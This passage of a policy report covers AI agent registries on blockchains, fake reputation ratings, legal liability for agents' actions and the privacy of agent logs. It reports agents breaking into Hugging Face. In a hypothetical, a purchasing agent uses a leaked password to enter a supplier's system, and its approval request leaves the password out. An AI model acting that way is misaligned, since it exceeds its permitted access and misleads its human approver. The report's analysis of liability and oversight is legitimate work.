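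The owner can also sell the token or give it away, which Chaffer's Agentbound Tokens would not allow. The registry clears the payment address when the token changes hands, but the ratings stay with the agent's number. A fraudster could therefore buy a good record instead of earning one. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed hands within two weeks. Most of the transfers took place in the first day and a half, and some platforms register agents in bulk and then pass them to their users, so the figure isn't evidence of a trade in reputations. On Base, an account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 entries, each to a different address.

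### How many entries lead to an agent

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026, by which time owners had registered 173,473 agents. They then tried to download each file that the entries linked to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
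| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

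Across the three chains, about 12,000 agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. The researchers call these services "live" in the paper's abstract, but they checked only that the file listed one, not that anything answered at the address, so the number of working agents could be lower. The strict definition of a valid file makes little difference, because counting services in files with the wrong format raises the shares on the three chains only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

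An owner may have an honest reason to leave an entry empty, such as reserving a number before the agent is ready. But few owners came back to add a file later. Of the Ethereum agents that gained a file after registration, 92% did so within a day. On BNB Smart Chain, most entries have a valid file, but the files are mostly copies. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is shared by 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain.

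*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) uses Liu's data to examine the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. Of these, 67 listed a service and 628 had at least one rating. Only 19 had a readable description, a service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain. One reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 ratings. Owners registered all 10,000 agents in under eight hours on launch day, so the results reflect a rush to register more than ordinary use of the registry. Xiong and colleagues also counted these agents, so the two studies are not fully independent. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, also reports many unused "zombie" agents, although its author asks readers whether the measurements are sound.

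### Who wrote the ratings

The reputation registry's one rule against self-praise bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get round this by creating a second address and rating the agent from there. Posing as several parties in this way is called a Sybil attack.

As another safeguard, early drafts required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. The version that went live lets any other address submit a rating. The old rule would have made it harder for a rival to post bad reviews, but an owner could still have authorised its own fake clients. According to one of those drafts, on Ethereum's standards site, Sybil attacks would still be possible.

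Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing where reviewers' money came from. A new address can't pay a fee until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's currency. The researchers found the first sender for each reviewer, then that sender's own first sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source, including trails that ran across two chains.

A shared funding source is good evidence of coordination, but not proof. Two strangers who buy ether from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but an exchange can send ether from an ordinary account. The method can also miss a fraudster who funds each address from a different source. The true share of fake reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

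Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. In a case on Base that the researchers traced separately, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never sent another transaction. A group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain is more puzzling. They wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of the scores were 70, which is an odd score to give if the aim was to promote the agents. The reviewers may have been part of an automated test. Whatever the purpose, a buyer would be wise to count all 20 as a single reviewer.

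Removing the flagged ratings would leave about 82% of all rated agents with no ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings are concentrated among the agents buyers would look at. Of the rated agents there with a valid file and a service, 81% had received some. Where those agents also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. Flagged ratings can also lower scores. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them from agents with other ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points.

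The ratings that nobody flagged aren't very informative either. On each chain, at least 98.7% of all ratings came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. An agent's reputation also depends on which chain the buyer checks. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on one chain did not predict the scores on the other.

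### What a good score costs

Suppose the building firm wants to hire an outside agent to compare timber prices, and considers only agents with an average of at least 90. One candidate has nine ratings that average 60. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating will move the average to a target *t* if its value is

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

In this case that is 10 × 90 − 9 × 60 = 360. The contract accepts this score because it allows any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The agent's owner can therefore reach the firm's threshold for about a quarter of a cent on Base. A rival could also use a single score to lower an agent's average. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

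Even with a ceiling of 100, the owner would need only 27 perfect scores, which would cost about 7 cents on Base and $1.49 on Ethereum. Most real agents would cost less to promote because they have so few ratings. The median agent on each chain needed only one perfect score to reach 90, even with the ceiling.

These attacks work on a buyer who averages every review. The registry's own summary function makes the buyer choose which reviewers to count, and the standard anticipates that other services will emerge to rate the reviewers. The building firm could count only the suppliers it already knows. That would protect it from fake reviews by strangers, but those suppliers have probably never dealt with the agent it wants to assess.

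Even scores from honest reviewers can be hard to compare, because the standard lets reviewers use the score field for percentages, response times or revenue in dollars, with a label to show which. Of the 764 scores above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures, and a program that ignored the labels would treat $1,600 of revenue as a rating of 1,600. The labels are also unreliable, since reviewers on Ethereum used "review" both for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100.

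Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a fake rating with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times that cost. Despite the high ratio, few thieves would go to much trouble for so small a sum. Some agents earn more than these figures show, because the researchers had to exclude payments made through shared wallets or escrow. They also did not examine whether fake ratings had caused anyone a loss.

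### Repairs, and what has changed since May

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard but have not built or tested them. Each change would leave a gap that a determined fraudster could use.

| Problem | Recommended change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty entries look like working agents | One standard test for a live entry, with search tools hiding the rest | A service can answer and still be useless |
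| Scores use different scales | A fixed unit and range for each label | Reviewers can lie within the range |
| One extreme score moves the average | A median or trimmed average, and a limit per reviewer | Fakes can outnumber honest ratings |
| Reviewers need no dealings with the agent | A link from each rating to a payment or task that others can verify | Owners can pay their own agents |
| Fake ratings cost almost nothing | A deposit, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more | Honest small clients may not bother |
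| One party poses as many | A cap on the influence of each funder or verified identity | A fraudster can use several funders |

The changes would have to work together. The median resists manipulation as long as fewer than half the ratings are fake, but the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base. Someone would have to filter out the fakes before the median was useful.

Requiring proof of payment looks like the strongest of the six, but to work it would have to establish that the payer and the agent's owner were different people, which a blockchain address can't show. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that already claimed such proof came from flagged reviewers. Most of those claims led to a real payment, so checking that money had moved would not have excluded them. An owner who pays their own agent from a second address gets the money back, apart from any fees.

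The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, but they don't say what the comments were. The proposers had already accepted in their drafts that open ratings would attract fakes, and had left it to others to filter them. A commenter in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, objects that the name is overstated and that the standard is really a registry of service addresses. In the May figures, most entries didn't meet even that description, since 93% had no valid file that listed a service. Another proposal on Ethereum's standards site, ERC-8126, would add five kinds of security check and a risk score from 0 to 100 for registered agents.

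The registry has kept growing. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Their figures come from a public index that shows fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the two counts can't be compared directly. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had about 10% of the agents and 79% of the ratings.

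Jin and colleagues also found 20,922 agents, or 5.4%, that listed a service using the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to tools. They sampled these agents on three chains and traced them to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. This is better evidence of activity than a registry entry, but it is still weak, because a wallet needed only one transaction to count, and that may have been the registration itself.

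### Would verified identities have made a difference?

These results come from a system where adding an entry costs little and nobody checks who adds it. They are strong evidence that the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents work, and that an average of ratings anyone can submit is a poor reason to trust an agent. They are much weaker evidence about registries that admit only verified people or companies, such as the one Estonia plans, because none of the studies examined such a registry.

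Verification would mainly raise the cost of the fraud. The operator with 80 addresses on Base submitted 800 ratings, which would have cost about $2 at the median fee. If each reviewer had needed a separate verified identity, the operator would have had to recruit 80 people. Paying each of them €200, as the fraudster in the earlier example paid a student, would have cost €16,000. Some frauds would still be profitable at that price, but a fraud aimed at agents that earn 70 cents probably would not be.

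A verified company can still leave its file empty, use the wrong scale or praise a partner it has never hired, but a victim would know whom to complain about.

The checks would also keep people out. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes that a software agent can't become a counterparty in conventional finance until an institution has opened an account, checked identities and settled who is liable. On a public blockchain it can start as soon as it has an address. A registry with bank-style checks would almost certainly have attracted far fewer than 173,473 entries in its first months, and some of the people kept out would have been honest developers who lacked the time or the documents to register.

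The building firm could keep its open entry and also have its credential from the chamber of commerce cover the address that owns number 4,127. The supplier could then ignore the ratings, but it would need to check that the address still owned the number, because the firm might have sold it.

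## What would the law do with the name on the record?

A supplier that traces agent number 4,127 to the building firm knows where to send a claim. Whether the firm owes anything depends on who was at fault, what the law requires of each party and what their contracts say.

A detailed record of an AI agent's actions can apparently help either side in court, even when nobody disputes whose agent it was. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own. It is still fighting a nonprofit's lawsuit under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and cites its own published technical report in its defence, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). But the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the incident reports, they would read like a "criminal indictment containing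 the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

### One break-in and four possible defendants

Suppose a buyer at the building firm asks its purchasing agent to find out whether an American supplier has shipped some timber. The supplier's website doesn't show the answer. The agent finds a password that one of the supplier's staff has left in public code, and asks for permission to "check the supplier's order system". The finance manager approves. The agent logs in with the password and corrupts the order database, which costs the supplier $20,000 to repair.

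| | Possible basis for a claim | Likely defence | What the record could help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | A defective product, or carelessness | The firm gave the agent too much freedom | Which model version ran, and with which safeguards |
| Operator (the firm) | Carelessness, by the firm or its staff | It took reasonable precautions | The agent's permissions and any earlier warnings |
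| User (the buyer) | An instruction that invited the break-in | The instruction was innocent | The exact words of the instruction |
| Approver (the manager) | Approving a break-in knowingly or carelessly | The request didn't mention the password | What the screen showed |

The firm is the easiest party to sue. As Dickinson Wright explains, a leading statement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the firm couldn't argue that its agent had acted independently. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada about its website's chatbot. California's AB 316 also rules out this defence (Rutherford, 2026, *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*). Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so the firm would probably also be liable for an employee's careless instruction or approval.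 The supplier would still have to show carelessness, such as the firm letting its agent use any password it found.

A criminal case would be much harder. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the building firm knew about the password. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for cases like Hugging Face. Two law firms have published analyses, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) and Alston & Bird (2026), and both treat the liability of a company whose agent breaks in unprompted as an open question. Victims who have lost at least $5,000 can also sue under the statute, but they would face the same problem of intent.

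Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could claim ignorance. Kajunju thinks that after several incidents, AI companies know what their agents can do. If courts accept that argument, a log of earlier attempts could help prove that a company knew the risk.

The model's developer might face a product liability claim. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward but did not decide whether the company was liable. The buyer and the manager would face little personal legal risk if the record showed that the question and the approval were innocent. If the request had read "log in with a password found online", the manager's signature would be strong evidence that the manager knowingly approved it.

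A record can also preserve an instruction without settling what it meant. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Both sides could agree on what the user wrote and still disagree about who should pay.

### Would a court care about the blockchain?

A court can use an ordinary log as evidence. Since 2017, US federal rules have let a qualified person certify that an electronic copy is authentic, typically by comparing hashes. Vermont goes further and presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic, but not that its contents are true. In a Vermont court, the statute would therefore help show that the record of the manager's approval is genuine, but not what the manager understood.

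Under EU law, courts presume that the entries in a "qualified electronic ledger" are intact and in the right order. Only providers that have passed an official assessment can run one, so anchoring a hash on Ethereum would not by itself create this presumption. A party could still submit the anchored record as ordinary evidence.

Good records can also hurt the firm that keeps them. If the building firm's log showed three earlier attempts to use other people's passwords, the supplier could argue that the firm had ignored a warning. A competitor that kept no log would leave its victims with less evidence. Voluntary logging may therefore appeal least to firms with the most to hide, unless courts hold missing records against them.

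The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business such as a timber company would have to rely on other law.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

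On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to address the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the hacking law to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy says heads of large AI companies could go to prison. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

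The wording about recklessness matters to the building firm. A reckless person normally knows of a serious risk and ignores it, and it isn't clear how a court would apply this test to software. Hawley's description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, applies the test to people instead, making companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Under that version, the firm could defend itself by showing that it had set sensible limits, and its log would be important evidence. The accounts of the bill don't mention any duty to keep such a log or to register an agent.

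The bill is not law. LaCasse's report on the hearing, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described the senators as announcing plans to introduce it, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they "announced" it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* still listed it among proposals on 18 November 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to start again.

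Their prospects may be better in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, presumably including Hawley's, to override him.

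Other proposals would help victims more directly. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ohm suggested to the Senate that consumers should be able to sue developers and operators under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He would also impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for serious physical injury or death. Strict liability would not cover the timber company's $20,000.

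### Contracts that pass the loss on

While legislators consider making developers pay, some developers are passing the risk to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The firm doesn't name the provider.

The timber company never agreed to those terms, so they wouldn't normally stop it from suing the provider. They do affect claims between the provider and the building firm. If the model's faulty safeguards caused the break-in and the building firm paid the $20,000, the terms might prevent it from recovering the money from the provider. A record could then prove that the model was at fault, but the building firm would still bear the loss. A large customer might negotiate better terms, but a small building firm probably has to accept the standard ones.

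The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers (companies that put AI systems to use), and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". Such rules would let evidence of fault affect who finally pays. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections that fit its principles.

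### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its strictest logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

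The Act doesn't require a blockchain, and its logging article doesn't require hashes or outside witnesses. An ordinary log can therefore comply even if its operator could rewrite it. The six-month minimum is also short compared with the years that victims often have to bring a claim. Storage is a poor reason for keeping it so short. At 10 megabytes a day, the building firm's records would take up about 1.8 gigabytes after six months and 37 gigabytes after ten years.

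The rules on human oversight are more demanding. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, the Act leaves companies to work out what effective oversight requires.

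The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, they probably wouldn't cover the building firm's purchasing agent, because buying timber and paying invoices aren't on the list. If the firm used an agent to rank job applicants, it would have to comply.

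A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim. Estonia's plan for agent codes addresses responsibility more directly by proposing that the person behind an agent is responsible for it, which would give victims an obvious person to pursue. But an individual who uses a commercial model to file a tax return can't inspect it, and would need a claim against the developer when the model was at fault. The industry association wanted certainty about who is ultimately responsible, which suggests that the October text hadn't settled the matter.

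### The manager as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

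After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. Her job was to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, which is a task people do badly.

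The finance manager could end up in a similar position. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a manager who does the same may not be unusually careless. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A permanent entry reading "approved by the finance manager" would make the manager easy to blame, but the record might not show the decision to send one person 500 requests a day.

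The record could protect the manager if it included the number of requests waiting, the time available for each and the exact text on the screen. If it showed that the manager had about 30 seconds per request and that this request never mentioned the password, the obvious questions would be why the firm had designed the job that way and why the agent had left the password out. Operators have little reason to record these details voluntarily, so a rule that requires approvals should also require operators to record them.

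Strict liability for companies would go further, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. The supplier could recover its $20,000 from the building firm without either side involving the manager. A company that pays regardless of fault also has a reason to reduce the number of bad requests its staff see. But strict liability can fall on a company that could have done little to prevent the harm, such as a small firm whose provider changed the model overnight. Strict liability works better if the firm can recover its loss from a provider whose fault caused it, which requires evidence and a contract that allows the claim.

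Insurance can pay victims even when the responsible firm has no money. If each of 1,000 firms had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss in a year, the average cost would be $2,000 per firm, before the insurer's expenses. But many might use the same model, and if one flaw in it caused losses at 100 firms in the same week, the claims would reach $200 million, a hundred times what the insurer expected for the whole year. Because of that risk, insurers would probably limit their cover or charge much more.

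Duties on developers, such as the Hawley–Murphy bill's requirement for reasonable safeguards, deal with faults that neither an approver nor an operator can fix. Courts would have to decide what was reasonable, and a developer would argue that it couldn't foresee every tool a customer might connect. These approaches to liability for agents are compatible, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) recommends more study of how to combine them.

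### Who could make registration and logging compulsory?

No single authority could require every operator in the world to register its agents and keep records. Most of the American plans are still bills, and they would give the work to different bodies.

| Measure | Body in charge | What it would require or offer | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities | Logs and human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
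| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Standards for identifying who is behind an agent | Federal contractors; voluntary for most others |
| AI AGENT Act | NIST and the Federal Trade Commission | Checks on agents' identity and actions, and a registry | Agents that want access to online platforms |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports and preserved evidence | AI companies |
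| AI LEAD Act | US attorney general | A US representative who can receive legal papers | Foreign developers |

NIST writes technical standards but isn't an enforcement agency. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give it a year to produce its standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Purchasing rules can spread a standard without a general law, though a building firm that never sells to the government could ignore it.

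Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would use access to websites as an incentive. NIST would identify or develop ways to check an agent's identity, registration status and actions. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents. If large platforms admitted registered agents and turned others away, registration could become necessary in practice even if no law banned unregistered agents. The bill would also give agents a duty of loyalty to their users, according to the one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). This would help someone whose agent secretly favoured a particular shop, but not the timber company, because the agent that broke into its database was trying to serve its user.

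In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising AI agents. The questions included how to keep tamper-resistant logs of agents' actions and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. A month earlier, Singapore's government had published a voluntary framework for agents. It recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and that organisations check over time whether this oversight still works. Neither document makes registration compulsory.

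Borders limit all these measures. The AI Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, and many foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU. The AI LEAD Act has a similar rule for the United States. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, a foreign developer that failed to name a representative could not deploy its AI system there, and the attorney general would publish a register of representatives. But this rule covers developers, and the building firm only operates an agent. Even if the timber company won in an American court, it might need a European court to enforce the judgment.

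The cost would fall most heavily on small operators. Storing and anchoring a day's records costs very little, but audits and legal advice don't get cheaper in proportion to the size of the business. If a compulsory audit cost €10,000 a year, a firm with one agent would pay €10,000 for that agent, while a firm with a thousand agents would pay €10 each. A regulator could reduce the burden by exempting low-value uses or by accepting an automated check of the log instead of a full audit. IAPP reports that California has recently adopted two laws on AI audits and independent safety assessments, so some of these costs may appear there first.

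The rules would also have to specify who may read the records. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give logs to national authorities that make a reasoned request. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve evidence for investigators, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its activity data, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked senators to require companies to disclose incident logs to third parties. The timber company would need only the entries about the break-in. It could ask a court to order the firm to disclose them, but only if the firm still had them.

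## Can a permanent record respect privacy and trade secrets?

The timber company needed only the log entries about the break-in, but the same log covers everything else the building firm's agents did. A personal assistant's log could reveal even more, because one agent may book a doctor, shop, write to friends and deal with the bank. Its log would combine information that no single clinic, shop or bank has.

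Encrypting the content hides less than one might expect. Suppose an assistant logs these actions in one week, and an outsider can read only the time, the tool and the other party:

| Time | Tool | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:05 | Phone | A cancer clinic |
| Monday, 08:20 | Email | The owner's employer |
| Tuesday, 22:40 | Web form | A life insurer |
| Thursday, 12:30 | Email | A solicitor who writes wills |
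| Friday, 07:50 | Payment | A pharmacy |

Most people would conclude that the owner has cancer. The owner may be helping a parent, but an employer who drew the wrong conclusion could pass the owner over for promotion.

Business logs have the same weakness. If the building firm's agents contact a surveyor, a crane hire company and a bank in a town that is about to build a school, a rival who reads none of the messages can still guess that the firm is bidding.

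Even hashes can reveal when a firm is active. Brömme would anchor human approvals immediately, so anyone watching the firm's blockchain address could count them. A rival who saw a jump from 50 a day to 120 just before a tender closed could infer that the firm was bidding. Publishing one root every hour, even when there was nothing to record, would hide the jump at little cost. Payments on a public blockchain are harder to hide, because an ordinary transfer shows the amount and both addresses. Anyone who looked up agent number 4,127 could find its payment address and see the payments in and out.

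### Erasure and correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data corrected and, in many cases, erased. It protects only people, so it covers the building firm's customers and finance manager but not its timber prices.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, published draft advice on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final text on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) generally advise keeping personal data off the blockchain. If an organisation has to put something there, it should be only a proof that data stored elsewhere exists.

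Suppose a customer orders a bathroom for a wheelchair user, the agent logs her phone number and diagnosis, and she later asks the firm to erase both. The firm may keep what tax law requires or what it needs for a legal claim, but it has to delete the rest. It can do this on its own server, but if the details were on Ethereum, every machine with a copy would have to delete them, and the firm controls none of those machines. The EDPB accepts that deletion may be impracticable but doesn't treat this as an excuse, because the firm should have considered such requests before choosing a blockchain. The customer's consent wouldn't solve this, since she can withdraw it.

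Correction can be easier. If the log wrongly states that she hasn't paid, the firm can add a later entry that cancels the first. The EDPB considers this enough in some cases, although the first entry stays visible. In others the firm has to erase the error. But an entry in an agent's log can be false about the customer and still accurately record why the agent sent her a demand for payment. The firm could keep the old entry on its own server, marked as wrong, for as long as she might sue over the demand.

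Data protection law also limits what smart contracts may decide. ETHOS would let them revoke an agent's certificate automatically. If a revocation affected someone seriously enough, the EDPB would require a way to contest it and involve a human, even after the contract had run.

### Who is responsible for a ledger with no owner?

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The building firm is the controller of its own log. It is less clear who is responsible for the copies on thousands of other people's machines.

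According to the EDPB, people whose machines only check that transactions meet technical rules may not be controllers, but they may become controllers, alone or jointly, if they choose which transactions to include or agree to change the blockchain's rules for purposes of their own. In that case the EDPB strongly encourages them to form a consortium or another legal entity, which would then be the controller. Such an entity is hard to imagine for Ethereum, which people can join from any country without giving a name.

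Some respondents to the draft guidelines wanted an exemption for decentralised blockchains, and some claimed the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". The EDPB (2026) rejected the exemption in its report on the consultation. It also refused to say that wallet addresses are never personal data. The finance manager's public key would therefore count as personal data if someone could reasonably link it to the manager, and so would the approvals signed with it.

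The EDPB also still prefers permissioned blockchains, where it is easier to identify who is responsible. Before joining a permissioned blockchain, members can sign contracts covering data transfers outside the EU.

### How to reverse a hash by guessing

A plain hash does little to protect data such as a phone number. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. A number with nine unknown digits has a billion possible values. A computer that calculates 100 million hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds.

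Trade secrets can be even easier to guess. If the firm published the hash of a sealed bid that was a whole number of euros between €100,000 and €999,999, a rival could find the bid in about a hundredth of a second.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the firm keeps secret and hashes together with the data:

published value = H(salt, phone number)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To test one phone number against the published hash, an attacker might have to try all of them, which would take about 10²³ years at the same speed. When the customer asks for erasure, the firm deletes her details and the salt. Nobody can then connect the hash to her, unless someone has kept a copy of the salt or the hash function is flawed. Each record needs its own salt, because deleting a shared salt would make every other record that used it impossible to check.

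The Flight Recorder's design suits this method, because the firm can delete a payload without breaking the chain of short records. The payload's hash stays in the chain, though, so it needs a salt to stop anyone who has the hash from testing guesses about the payload. Proofs can also reveal hashes. One of the 15 hashes in the proof the firm sent its insurer belonged to the neighbouring record, and without a salt the insurer could test guesses about an action that did not concern it.

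The EDPB treats even a salted hash of personal data as personal data, and its advice on using salted hashes isn't entirely consistent. In one passage it presents them as a way to record that data existed, but in a later one it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because it is so hard to erase or correct. Neither passage mentions Merkle trees, so it is unclear whether a root covering 20,000 records is personal data about everyone in them. If the firm salts each record, the risk to any of those people seems very small.

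### Personal data for one holder and not for another

Whether a hash is personal data may depend on who has it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held that data under a pseudonym is not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone (National Law Review, *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*, 2026). The building firm has the salts, so a root might be personal data for the firm but not for a stranger who runs an Ethereum machine.

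Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can also be personal for one holder and not for another. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) notes an exception for companies that process data on the firm's instructions. They must treat the data as personal if the firm can identify the people in it. A contractor that stores the firm's hashes could therefore have legal duties that an independent witness does not.

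Removing the owner's name would not make the assistant's log anonymous. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* describes the draft guidelines' three tests for anonymity, and the log would probably fail them all. The five actions together may be unique to one person, and someone could match them with the clinic's appointments and use them to guess about that person's health.

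These rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on amending the GDPR. That position would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when pseudonymised data falls under it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* say that user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the law. An agent code is much like a user ID, so the rules might not apply to a shop that collected codes but couldn't look up their owners. Talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October.

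### What each remedy leaves exposed

| Remedy | What it hides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Content kept off the ledger | The content, from the public | The time of each anchor; everything, to the operator |
| Salted hash | Values that outsiders could guess | The match, to anyone who kept the data and the salt |
| Encryption with a destroyed key | The content, once no copy of the key exists | The time and size; the content too, if the encryption fails |
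| Permissioned blockchain | Everything on it, from non-members | Everything its members can read |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the proven statement | What many statements reveal together |

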